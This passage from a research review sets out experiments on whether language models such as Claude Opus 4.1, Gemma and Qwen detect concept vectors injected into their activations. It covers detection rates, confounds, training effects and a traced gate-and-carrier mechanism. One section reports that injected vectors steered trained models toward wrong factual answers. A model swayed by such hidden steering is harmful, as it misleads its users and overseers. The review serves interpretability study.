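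Another possible predictor of detection is how strongly the vector favors the concept's name as an output. Macar and colleagues multiplied each concept vector by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into logits, and took the highest score for any form of the concept's name, such as "Bread" or "bread". They could do this for the 419 concepts whose names are single tokens. The score has a rank correlation of 0.605 with the vector's position along the main direction, but only 0.367 with detection.

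These numbers suggest that the score is related to detection only through the main direction. If so, its correlation with detection should be roughly the product of the other two correlations, $0.605 \times 0.607 = 0.367$, which is the observed value. Consistent with this, detection didn't increase when Macar and colleagues rotated the vectors of rarely detected concepts toward the nearest output words.

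A regression can use the whole vector instead of one direction. It predicts a concept's detection rate as a weighted sum of the 5,376 numbers in its vector. Because there are many more weights than concepts, Macar and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and tested the predictions on concepts that they had left out of the fitting. The usual measure of success is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (y_c - \hat y_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c - \bar y)^2}$$

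where $y_c$ is the detection rate of concept $c$, $\hat y_c$ is the prediction, and $\bar y$ is the average rate. A value of 0 means that the regression does no better than always guessing the average. The regression reached 0.444, so it explains 44.4% of the variance in detection rates. Position along the main direction explains 30.9% by itself.

Random error can account for little of the unexplained variation, because 100 trials measure each concept's rate to within about 10 percentage points and the rates range from 0% to 100%. Predictions from the model's activity in later layers explain 62.4% of the variation, which suggests that those layers combine parts of the vector in ways that a weighted sum does not capture.

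### Two tests for a single "yes" direction

When Macar and colleagues added the main direction while Gemma answered ordinary questions, the answers became more enthusiastic and assertive and less cautious. Concepts like "garlic" may simply point in a direction that makes the model more willing to say yes. The yes-bias controls can't fully rule this out, so they tested it on the vectors themselves.

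Their swap experiment splits each concept vector into the part along the main direction and the remainder. With $\hat d$ for the main direction scaled to length 1,

$$v = (v \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d + r$$

In an invented example, the "bread" vector is $(1, -2, 2)$ and $\hat d$ is $(0, 0, 1)$, so the part along the main direction is $(0, 0, 2)$ and the remainder is $(1, -2, 0)$. Suppose Gemma often detects "bread" but rarely detects another concept, whose vector is $(3, 1, -1)$. Replacing the main part of "bread" with the other concept's main part produces $(1, -2, -1)$, while replacing only the remainder produces $(3, 1, 2)$. The experimenter injects these mixed vectors and measures how often the model reports a thought.

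If the main direction decided everything, swapping the main parts should make the two groups trade places, and swapping the remainders should change nothing. The detection rates show that both parts matter:

| Concepts | Original vector | Main part swapped | Remainder swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Each swap closes between 38% and 47% of the gap between the groups. However, the difference between two averages may be a poor estimate of the true "yes" direction, in which case the remainder still contains some of it. Macar and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the direction found by the ridge regression, their best single predictor of detection. The remainder mattered even more this time. Swapping it cut detection of the often detected concepts from 65.3% to 31.6%, while swapping the part along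 the regression direction cut it only to 49.6%. The regression direction is also an estimate, so this result reduces the concern but doesn't rule it out.

The test with opposite directions avoids the problem because it doesn't require an estimate. Suppose that Gemma reports a thought whenever the injected vector $x$ extends far enough along some direction $w$, so that $w \cdot x$ is greater than a threshold $t$. The threshold can't be negative, or the model would also report a thought when nothing was injected. Now take two concept vectors $A$ and $B$ and inject first $A - B$, then $B - A$. If both led to a report, we would have

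$$w \cdot (A - B) > t \quad \text{and} \quad -\,w \cdot (A - B) > t$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $0 > 2t$, which is impossible, so no single direction can account for both reports.

For 23.3% of the 1,000 pairs of often detected concepts in the experiment described earlier, the model reported an injection whichever vector was subtracted from the other. Two often detected vectors tend to point the same way along the main direction, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of that component. Something in the difference other than the main direction must be setting off the detection.

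A mechanism that responded only to the size of the injection would also respond to both directions. But it should respond about as often to pairs of rarely detected concepts, for which both injections seldom worked, as to other pairs. It should also respond to random vectors, which Gemma did not do in Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' experiment.

To find the other directions, Macar and colleagues removed the main one from the often detected vectors and identified the three directions along which the remainders vary most. One runs from casual to formal language, another from concrete to abstract, and the third from emotions to careers, with words like "regret" at one end and "surgeons" at the other. Injecting along each direction, toward either end, also led Gemma to report a thought. The main direction clearly has a large influence on detection, but a vector that points away from it can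 still be easy to detect because Gemma also responds to changes along several other directions.

### Fixing the list in advance

The choice of words can change the reported detection rate. In the Gemma results, with the same layer, strength and prompt, a list drawn from the 242 often detected concepts would give a rate of about 66%, and a list drawn from the other 258 would give about 9%. Researchers can easily skew a list in a similar way by accident, for instance by dropping words whose vectors "don't work" after seeing the first results.

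Researchers can avoid this by fixing the list before the experiment and keeping some words for the final test. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used 50 of their concepts to choose the injection layer and strength for Gemma, and kept the other 100 for evaluation. The model detected and named 38% of the first group and 33% of the second, without claiming to see them. The rate was 41.7% on another list, which named 36 kinds of object from a standard collection of photographs. These differences could all be due to chance, but they show how much the rate can vary between reasonable lists. Deliberate selection can also be legitimate, as with the concepts that Zou and colleagues screened.

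Even with a random list, repeated trials with the same concept help only up to a point, as explained earlier. If an experimenter tests $K$ concepts with $m$ trials each, the squared standard error of the average rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{s^2}{K m}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true rates between concepts and $s^2$ is the average variance between trials with the same concept. More trials per concept shrink only the second term. The gap between Gemma's two groups implies that $\sigma$ is at least 29 points. With that value, 500 trials spread over 50 concepts give a standard error of about 4.4 points, while 500 trials on 500 different concepts give about 2.2. One trial per concept is therefore the best way to estimate the average, but it can't show which concepts the model detects.

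The choice of concepts can bias comparisons between models, even when both are tested on the same list. If Opus 4.1 really does better with abstract nouns and Gemma with concrete ones, a list of words like "justice" and "betrayal" would favor Opus, while one with words like "garlic" and "scorpions" would favor Gemma. Sampling words at random from a large vocabulary and reporting results for each category would at least show where a model's advantage comes from.

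Accuracy for each concept also needs to be compared with how often the model chooses that concept when a different one is injected, because accuracy alone can be misleading. In the nine-concept task from *Latent Introspection*, the model almost always chose "programming" when that concept was injected, but it also chose "programming" in 43% of all trials. It chose "fear" only 10.2% of the time when that concept was injected, but this was 6.6 times as often as when another concept was injected, a larger relative increase than for "programming".

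## Comparing models, training stages and ways of asking

The studies measure different things over different sets of trials, so their rates are not directly comparable with the best-known figure from these experiments, Opus 4.1's hit rate of about 20%. The table gives the denominator for each rate.

| Model | What the rate measures | Rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Hits | About 20% | All 50 injected trials at each model's best layer and strength |
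| Qwen3-235B | Detection | 53.9% | Coherent answers and denials among 4,105 trials at layer 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | Correct naming | 13.9% | The same, at layer 70 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Detection | 31.7% | Coherent answers and denials among 3,284 trials at layer 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Correct naming | 12.9% | The same trials |
| Gemma-3-27B | Detection | 38% | All 50,000 injected trials at layer 37 |
| Gemma-3-27B, shown a gray image | Hits in which the model doesn't also claim to see the concept | 34.7% | All 150 injected trials at layer 37 |

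The Claude rates come from Lindsey, and the Qwen and Llama rates from Lederman and Mahowald. The first Gemma rate comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and the second from Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues.

Gemma's 34.7% doesn't show that it is better at the task than Opus 4.1. All 150 concepts in Gemma's experiment are drawable objects, and Gemma does best with concrete words, whereas Lindsey chose words at random. Gemma also filled in a short form with one line for the injection and one for the concept, while Opus 4.1 answered in free text, and a judge could fail it for garbled wording or for mentioning the concept too early.

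### Claude models and capability

Lindsey compared nine released models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. The two newest and most capable, Opus 4 and 4.1, did best. Among the other seven, scores don't correlate strongly with general capability.

The lack of a pattern among those seven is weak evidence, because 50 trials can hardly distinguish a true hit rate of 4% from one of 8%. Some of the older models were also reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their helpful-only versions did better, so a low score can reflect that reluctance. Lindsey says it is unclear whether the gaps between models come from the original training, the post-training or both.

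Opus 4 and 4.1 also came first in Lindsey's experiments on repeating a sentence during an injection and on out-of-place words, which makes it less likely that their lead is due to luck. Their lead didn't extend to the test in which Lindsey told models to think about a word while copying out an unrelated sentence. The activations of all the models shifted toward the vector for that word, whatever their general ability.

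Lindsey ran these tests before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison ends with Opus 4.1. It can't show whether the lead of the two newest models tested was the start of a trend.

### Open models

Larger open models do not consistently detect or name injected concepts better than smaller ones. Llama 3.1 405B is the largest model that Lederman and Mahowald tested, but it reported fewer injections than Qwen3-235B, which uses only about 22 billion of its parameters per token. In the experiment with gray images, Gemma-3-27B named far more concepts than the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested seven open models before training them to detect injections. Llama 3 8B reported 8.1% of injections, and Llama 3 70B reported only 1.7%.

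Results can conflict even for a single model. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no answers that meet Lindsey's strict definition of a hit, either in a fine sweep of injection strengths or in a further sweep at layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald report correct names in up to 12.9% of usable answers from the same model.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Lederman and Mahowald grade more leniently than Lindsey and exclude garbled answers from the count. In their experiment, Llama detected the most injections at layer 30 and the fewest at layer 70, so the post's second sweep covered a part of the model where hits should be rare however they are counted. The post also cites their view that detection is content-agnostic, which would make strict hits rare too.

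Models also differ in when they raise false alarms. InternVL3.5-8B never reported an injected thought on control trials with a gray image. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed it 151 pictures of objects without an injection, it reported an injected thought for 150 of them, and often named an association such as "ripe" for an apple. Gemma made this mistake only with a reworded prompt.

In the broadest comparison so far, a review from December 2026, Shiller reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and examined how the results relate to what models have learned to say about themselves. Many assistants deny having mental states, so they may answer "no" whatever their activations contain. This makes it hard to compare models by their rate of "yes" answers, which depends partly on how strongly each model tends to deny having mental states.

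Shiller then tested how much of the evidence could be explained without introspection. Complicating factors can explain much of what looks like metacognitive access, and Shiller thinks they generally undermine the case for introspection, although definitive conclusions are still out of reach. *Introspection or entropy?*, the earlier study of 14 open models, concluded more firmly that current open models fail both of its conditions for introspection.

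Part of Shiller's argument is about the burden of proof. It assumes that we shouldn't expect introspection by default from the way companies train language models. If so, and if simpler explanations cover similar results in open models, then researchers with access to closed models have to show that those models are different. Shiller acknowledges that nobody outside the leading companies can directly test the most plausible candidates for introspection.

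This demand seems fair. Lindsey checked Claude for a yes-bias only by counting answers. Anthropic could start to meet the demand by running the logit comparison that settled the question for Llama 3.1 8B, which would be more informative. The argument is less convincing for Gemma-3-27B, an open model that has already passed several of the harder tests, including the one with vectors that point in opposite directions.

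### When in training the ability appears

Base models don't distinguish injected trials from controls, as the high false positive rates of Gemma's base model showed. Something in post-training must produce this ability, but post-training has several stages, and most companies publish only the final model. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B also released versions saved after each stage, and Macar and colleagues tested them on Lindsey's 50 concepts.

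After the base model, the first training stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The SFT version of OLMo often claimed to detect an injected thought, but it did so no more often when there was one than when there wasn't. The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. After DPO, false positives fell to about zero, while the model still reported some of the injections. Reinforcement learning came after DPO, so it can't have produced the ability.

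The difference between the two kinds of training is easiest to see in what they reward. SFT raises the probability of the example answer. DPO compares the model $\pi$ with a frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from before this stage, and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

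where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the better answer, $y^-$ the worse one, $\beta$ a constant, and $\sigma$ the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model improves its score by making the better answer more likely *relative to* the worse one.

To find out which part of DPO matters, Macar and colleagues trained the SFT version in several ways, each time with one pass over 5,000 pairs. The table also includes the two official versions. The first column of numbers is the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points, for injections at layer 25 and strength 4.

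| Training | Detection minus false positives | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Another loss that contrasts the two answers | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| Official DPO version | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| DPO with shuffled pairs | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Official SFT version | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Imitating the better answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
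| Imitating the worse answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| DPO with the pairs reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

The model learns to detect injections from the contrast between better and worse answers. Training it to imitate the better answers doesn't help, even with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model (−15.6 points). The subject matter of the pairs makes little difference. DPO still worked when the researchers removed any one domain from the data, and training on any single domain produced at least a small effect, so the model can't have learned to detect injections from a few examples about AI and its inner life.

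The hit rates alone would have been misleading. A model trained to imitate the better answers has a higher hit rate than the official DPO version (4.6% against 3.5%), but it claims to detect an injected thought even more often when there is none.

The negative scores mean that an injection makes the model less likely to claim that it detects a thought. The scoring method probably explains at least part of this, because it counts an incoherent answer as no detection, and injections make some answers incoherent. A model that claims to detect a thought half the time, whether or not one was injected, will therefore score below zero.

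Macar and colleagues also got above-chance detection by applying DPO to Gemma's base model, so the result doesn't depend on OLMo alone. But OLMo's official DPO version is less than 10 points better than chance, and its hit rate is a fraction of Opus 4.1's. It isn't clear why contrasting answers should matter. Learning to prefer one plausible answer to another may teach a model when its first inclination is wrong, and that could also help it detect a concept that doesn't belong, but these experiments don't test the idea.

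Some parts of post-training don't help models detect injections. Weakening a model's tendency to refuse, for example, generally makes it report many more injections but also produces a few more false positives.

### How the question is worded

To see whether Opus 4.1 needs the explanation of injected thoughts, Lindsey left it out and asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" The injections used the best layer from the main experiment and a strength of 2. The model answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and in 42% of 50 trials with one, but only two of those 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

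A rise from 20% to 42% is unlikely to be chance, so the injection affects the answer. But most of the additional "yes" answers contain nothing that connects them to the injection. Two in 50 is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 13%, compared with about 20% for the standard prompt. Lindsey concludes that the explanation strengthens the ability, but that a little of it may be present without the explanation. The explanation also seems to prevent false alarms, since Opus 4.1 never claimed an injected thought on a control trial with the standard prompt.

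The Claude models differed more on two other questions, "What are you thinking about?" and "What's going on in your mind?" Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept much more often than the rest. Lindsey treats this as suggestive at most, because the "love" problem applies again to these questions.

Small changes to the prompt can also matter. In the experiment where a model reports a concept and repeats a sentence, Lindsey found that removing the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models much worse at the task. Lindsey therefore presents the experiment's result as proof that the ability exists, not as a measure of how general it is.

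Macar and colleagues tried seven prompts on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B. In one, they told the model that only 20% of trials contain an injection, when half do, and asked it to be conservative. Both models still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives. A rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. The two prompts that raised the false positive rate, one vague about injections and one that didn't mention them, also reduced detections, so the models weren't simply more likely to answer yes.

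The form of the conversation matters less. Gemma detected fewer injections when the researchers removed its special chat formatting, left out the roles of user and assistant, or had the "user" do the detecting, but it still detected some and raised no false alarms. The researchers tested all these variants at only one layer and one strength, and a prompt that does badly at that setting might do better at another.

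*Latent Introspection* reports the largest effect of wording. In their summary of the work, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues explain that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B will almost certainly say no when asked plainly. Adding the document on how models can access their earlier computations raised the probability of "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9% on injected trials, but only from 0.2% to 0.8% on control trials.

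The document makes the model more willing to say "yes" in general, but this explains only a small part of its effect on injected trials. On control trials, which had no injection, the document multiplied the odds of "yes" by about four. The same multiplier on injected trials would have raised the probability of "yes" from 0.3% to only about 1.2%. The other 38 points or so of the increase must come from an interaction, in which the document makes the injection itself affect the answer much more.

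A rate close to zero in such trials can be due to the prompt as much as the model. Finding nothing in a new model with a single wording is therefore little evidence of what the model could do with another.

### Training a model to detect injections

Macar and colleagues also looked for the smallest change to Gemma that would make it better at the task. They left the model's existing weights unchanged and trained a single bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the output of one MLP on every trial, with or without an injection. For each of 400 concepts, they used ten injected trials and ten controls, with injections at layers 29 to 55 and strengths of 2 to 5. The correct answer on an injected trial was a sentence such as "Yes, I detect an injected thought about the word 'bread'", and the correct answer on a control trial was a plain denial.

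They then tested the model on 100 concepts that were not used in training. Adding the bias vector at layer 29, where it worked best, raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the hit rate by 54.7, still with no false positives. It raised the forced naming rate by only 21.9 points.

A gain of 74.7 points means the starting rate was at most 25.3%, well below the 38% that Gemma detects at its best layer and strength. From 38%, the largest possible gain is 62 points. The improvement is very large either way, but part of the 74.7 points comes from the low starting rate.

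The hit rate probably rose so much partly because of the sentence the model learned. In Gemma's ordinary answers, the claim of a thought may be followed by hesitation, a description or a guess. The trained sentence puts the name right after the claim, while the injected vector still makes the right word more likely.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa went further and used LoRA to train parts of the attention components and MLPs throughout seven open models. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The training set had 500 concepts. Half of its detection examples contained an injected concept, and another quarter paired an injected concept with a prompt that suggested a different one. The rest were split equally between injected random vectors and no injection.

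They injected each vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. The vector was not active while the model wrote its answer. The table gives the results for 121 new concepts, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Correct naming after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
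| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models had any false positives on trials without an injection. The two models that improved least are small, but size isn't decisive here either, since Qwen 2.5 7B did almost as well as a Llama model ten times its size.

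It is less surprising than it may seem that training works so well. Fonseca Rivera and Africa show that, under simple assumptions, the best possible detector for a known vector $v$ is a weighted sum of the activations compared with a threshold, which a network can easily learn. They treat the normal variation in activations between prompts as a bell curve in many dimensions, with covariance $\Sigma$. How well the detector can work then depends on the signal-to-noise ratio

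$$\text{SNR} = \alpha \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

This ratio grows with the injection strength $\alpha$, and it is larger when ordinary activations vary little in the direction of $v$. If $v$ has a length of 3 and activations vary independently in every direction with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is $1.5\alpha$. At a strength of 0.5 it is 0.75, so the change is smaller than the ordinary variation and hard to detect. At a strength of 2 it is 3, and a detector will rarely miss the change. After training, Gemma 2 9B followed a similar pattern, detecting almost no injections at strengths below 1 and more than 90% at a strength of 2.

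The training lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying only 70% of the learned correction kept detection at 77% and raised the MMLU score to 67.0% and the GSM8K score to 66.5%. The Qwen models' scores fell less.

Training models to report injections reliably also didn't stop the injections from changing their other answers. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked five of the trained models factual questions while injecting vectors that pushed toward a particular wrong answer. All five gave that answer more often than they had before training. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong injections made the original models write nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and repeated the wrong answer.

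### Does training reveal an ability or install one?

Macar and colleagues conclude that introspective capacity is "underelicited", meaning that the model has more of it than its normal answers show. If training only brings out existing capacity, the low rates for untrained models understate what those models can do. But if training builds a new detector, the high rates describe the trained model and are weak evidence about the original.

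Prompting gives the clearest evidence for a hidden ability, because it changes no parameters. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B must already have had whatever it used to reach 39.9% when it answered "no" to the plain prompt. Lederman and Mahowald found signs of a similar hidden ability in larger models. They used the logit lens to read the middle layers of Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on trials where the models coherently denied an injection. In those layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials, but later layers suppressed the "yes" again.

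The bias vector supports a similar conclusion. It is the same on every trial, so it carries no information about whether there was an injection. Any difference between the model's answers on injected and control trials must come from Gemma's original parameters. An invented example shows how a constant vector can still change the answers so much. As before, $d$ is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no".

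| | $d$ before | P(yes) before | $d$ after adding 8 | P(yes) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control trial | −12 | 0.0006% | −4 | 1.8% |
| Injected trial | −4 | 1.8% | 4 | 98.2% |

This model already separates the two kinds of trial but answers "no" to both, so adding the same amount everywhere raises its detection rate to 98% with hardly any false positives. Gemma's case is probably more complicated, but Macar and colleagues interpret it in much the same way. They think the bias vector mainly gives the model a more assertive style of reporting. The vector also helps with injections at layers after its own, and it leaves the pattern of which layers matter largely unchanged.

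The bias vector can't show whether the gap of 8 between the rows in the example is a response to the injection itself or a push toward "yes" that would appear with any question. Separating the two requires asking the trained model unrelated questions while injecting concepts.

Fine-tuning with LoRA is different, because it adjusts the whole model and so has enough capacity to add a new detector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested what their Gemma model had learned by injecting vectors computed in other ways and scaled to the same length. The model detected 64% to 96% of vectors from methods that give nearly the same directions as the training vectors, but only 1% to 9% from three methods that give different directions. They conclude that the model learned to recognize a family of directions rather than anomalies in general. The model also rejected 94% of random vectors, but its training had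 included random vectors, so this result shows only that the training worked.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa infer that training the Gemma model redirected an existing computation instead of building one from scratch. In the trained model, the effects of different concept vectors gradually turn toward one shared direction on their way to the last layer, and the model reports an injection when they reach that direction. A simple formula that predicts this change works almost as well for the model before training (a similarity of 0.79 between predicted and actual effects, compared with 0.83 after), but there the effects end up in a different direction that doesn't lead to a report. This prior ability is modest, because any network passes a change in one layer on to the next. Before training, the model lacked a connection between the change and the words "I detect an injected thought".

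Preference training, an earlier stage, could also either develop the ability to detect injections or only bring out one the base model already has. Ordinary DPO doesn't involve injected concepts, so it can't teach detection directly. But Macar and colleagues found that a component important for detection in Gemma responds to injections much more weakly in the base version, which they take as a sign that post-training develops the mechanism. Post-training may build most of the ability even if the finished assistant seldom uses it until a prompt or a bias vector brings it out.

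A result obtained without training on the task is stronger evidence of introspection than a higher one obtained with it. A model trained on thousands of injections with the right answers can score well by learning to recognize their effects in its later layers. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues similarly note that trained reports may rely on signals that merely accompany the state in question. The 95.5% for Qwen 2.5 32B shows that the information is available to a model. The 20% for Opus 4.1 is harder to explain because, as far as anyone has reported, its training didn't reward it for noticing injections.

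## Tracing the detection inside the model

The experiments so far measure detection by the model's answers. To find out how an injected vector leads the model to answer "yes", researchers have to change individual components inside the model and see which changes affect the answer. Two groups have done this with open-weight models, and their results can be compared with a mechanism Lindsey proposed in 2025.

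### The anomaly detector

Lindsey conjectured that the model might have an anomaly detector, a mechanism that responds when activations differ from what the context would normally produce. Because Opus 4.1 detects some injected concepts and misses others, the detector may respond only to differences in certain directions.

An MLP could do a simple version of this job. It contains many neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and becomes active if the sum is large enough. To detect departures from a fixed baseline $h_0$, an MLP could use one neuron for each direction $w$ that it needs to watch:

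$$a = \max\left(0,\; w \cdot (h - h_0) - t\right)$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activity and $t$ is a threshold. But what counts as normal depends on the text. Activity related to bread is normal in a conversation about baking and odd in one about neural networks. Lindsey therefore thinks the real mechanism must be more sophisticated than a single layer with a fixed baseline.

It is also unclear why training would produce such a detector. The models never encountered injected concepts in training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. Lindsey suggests that a related ability, checking whether a word in the model's output was intended, developed because tracking how likely each word was helps a model predict the words that follow. An anomaly detector might have a similar ordinary use, but in 2025 nobody had found one.

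### One important layer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* looked for the mechanism behind detection in Gemma-3-27B, mostly with injections at layer 37 of 62. The researchers used two methods, ablation and patching. In ablation, they run an injected trial but replace one component's output with its average from control trials, so the component behaves as if nothing had been injected. If detection falls, the component was helping to produce it. In patching, they run a control trial but give one component the output it had on an injected trial. If the model now reports an injected thought, that component can produce some of the effect by itself.

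Macar and colleagues found that the layer 45 MLP contributes most to detection among the MLPs after the injection. Ablating it cut the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only component whose patched output significantly raised detection on control trials. When they injected at layer 29 instead, ablating the same MLP still had the largest effect, so its importance doesn't depend on being a fixed distance from the injection.

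Ablating the attention in any one layer had little effect. The researchers also examined 50 attention heads, the parallel units within each layer's attention, and no single head's output made it much easier to predict which concepts the model would detect. Ablating the layer-45 MLP left more than half of the detections intact, so other components must contribute too.

### Evidence carriers and gates

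A single neuron can be hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated things. Macar and colleagues therefore used transcoders that Google has published for Gemma. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates an MLP using many more units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each of these transcoders has about 262,000 features, and each feature reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

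Some features push the model's answer toward "no". The researchers scored each feature by how much its output favored "yes" over "no" at the last token of the prompt, and called the 200 features with the most negative scores "gates". The top-ranked gate is in layer 45. In ordinary text, it is most active just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no" or "a resounding NO". Another gate, in layer 50, responds to phrases like "look no further" and "to no avail".

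The gates are most active when nothing is injected. Their activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers inject the vector or its reverse, so a graph of activity against strength looks like an upside-down V.

No single feature could produce this shape directly from the injected vector, because a feature's activity can only rise or only fall as the vector moves along one line. Some earlier features must do part of the work. In an invented example, let $s$ be the injection strength, with negative values for the reversed vector, and suppose there are two earlier features:

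$$c_1 = \max(0, s), \qquad c_2 = \max(0, -s)$$

A gate with an activity of 3 on control trials, which both features suppress, then has the activity

$$g = \max(0,\; 3 - c_1 - c_2) = \max(0,\; 3 - |s|)$$

At a strength of 2 or −2 the gate's activity falls to 1, and at 4 or −4 it falls to 0.

Macar and colleagues looked for features that act as $c_1$ and $c_2$ and called them evidence carriers. They become more active as the injection gets stronger, and their output suppresses the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of them, most heavily concentrated in layer 38, right after the injection, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61. Some carriers respond to subjects related to the injected concept, such as geological terms for "granite" or astronomy for "constellations". Others respond to interjections and informal transitions, and are active for many concepts.

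The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. The injected vector activates many evidence carriers in the layers just after the injection.
2. Together, the carriers suppress the gates in later layers.
3. The gates stop pushing the answer toward "no".
4. With less pushing it toward "no", the model can answer "yes".

### Following "bread" through the layers

Gemma detects "bread" in 91% of trials. To trace how the vector for "bread" affects the answer, Macar and colleagues calculated each feature's contribution as the product of two rates: how much the feature's activity changes with the injection strength, and how much the answer changes with the feature's activity. With $L$ for a measure of the answer, such as the logit difference between "yes" and "no", and $A_f$ for the activity of feature $f$ in a given layer, the total effect is approximately

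$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} \approx \sum_f \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_f}\, \frac{\partial A_f}{\partial s}$$

If a feature's activity rises by 3 for each unit of injection strength, and each unit of activity adds 0.2 to the logit difference, the feature contributes 0.6 per unit of strength. Both rates change as the injection gets stronger, so the researchers added up the contributions from zero to full strength.

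At layer 37, the "bread" vector activates features related to food, including one that responds to descriptions of meals, and others unrelated to food. These feed into evidence carriers in the following layers. For one of the gates in layer 45, the strongest carriers for "bread" include a feature for informal interjections, which also responds to "trees" and "monuments". Many of the paths meet at the top-ranked gate in layer 45, which is one of the most important features in the graph.

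With the learned bias vector described earlier, this gate matters less and the features in the last few layers matter more. In that version, the researchers could trace how information about food becomes information about how to answer. The path runs from the meal feature, through a feature for the boundary between questions and answers, to a layer 60 feature that is active just before words like "yes".

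These graphs describe one model's response to one prompt, and they rely on transcoders that only approximate the MLPs. Interventions on the features provide more important evidence.

### Testing the gates and the carriers

The word "ablation" can be misleading for gates. Macar and colleagues ablate a feature by resetting it to its value on a control trial, when gates are most active, so ablating a gate switches it back on. Patching a gate into a control trial switches it off, even though no concept has been injected. The tests in the table used 100 randomly chosen concepts.

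| Intervention | Detection rate | Forced naming rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top gates reset on injected trials | 39.5% → 10.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| 441,000 evidence carriers reset on injected trials | 38.6% → 13.8% | 57.7% → 38.3% |
| Gates patched into control trials | Up to 25.1% | |
| All identified carriers patched into control trials | About 10.5% | |

Resetting the gates removes about three quarters of the detections but only a fifth of the correct names. The model can still complete "The thought is about" with the right word in many trials, but it seldom reports a thought on its own. This is close to the dissociation Singh and colleagues ask for, since the concept still influences the model while the report mostly disappears.

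The researchers selected the gates for promoting "no", but this does not seem to have guaranteed the result. Resetting the features that most promote "yes", which they selected in the same way, hardly changed detection. The patching result is also hard to explain by the selection. Switching off the gates makes Gemma report an injected thought in up to a quarter of trials that have none.

That is still well below the 39.5% that a real injection produces. The gates can account for much of the detection but not all of it, and the top-ranked gate's activity poorly predicts which concepts Gemma will detect. It correlates at −0.85 with injection strength but only −0.23 with detection. The gate is somewhat less suppressed for concepts that Gemma rarely detects, so some misses may occur because the injection doesn't suppress the gates enough.

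The evidence carriers differ in that no small group of them is necessary for detection. The researchers had to reset hundreds of thousands of them, about 7% of all the features in the layers they studied, to remove most of the detections. Resetting all the carriers for the top-ranked gate roughly doubled its activity on injected trials, and resetting only the top 5% raised it substantially. Resetting features with little connection to the gate left its activity almost unchanged.

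Resetting the carriers also reduces correct naming more than resetting the gates does. This makes sense if the carriers hold information about the concept and the gates mostly don't. It also suggests that Lederman and Mahowald are partly right that detection contains little or no information about the concept. In Gemma, their description fits the later part of the circuit much better than the earlier part.

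### Is it really an anomaly detector?

One experiment supports the idea that Gemma computes something like surprise. Adding the main direction, the average difference between often and rarely detected concept vectors, makes Gemma's answers to ordinary questions sound more assertive but no more surprised. When Macar and colleagues instead added the same difference calculated from the activations at layer 45, the answers also sounded more surprised. The intervening layers seem to add a signal of novelty that isn't in the concept vectors.

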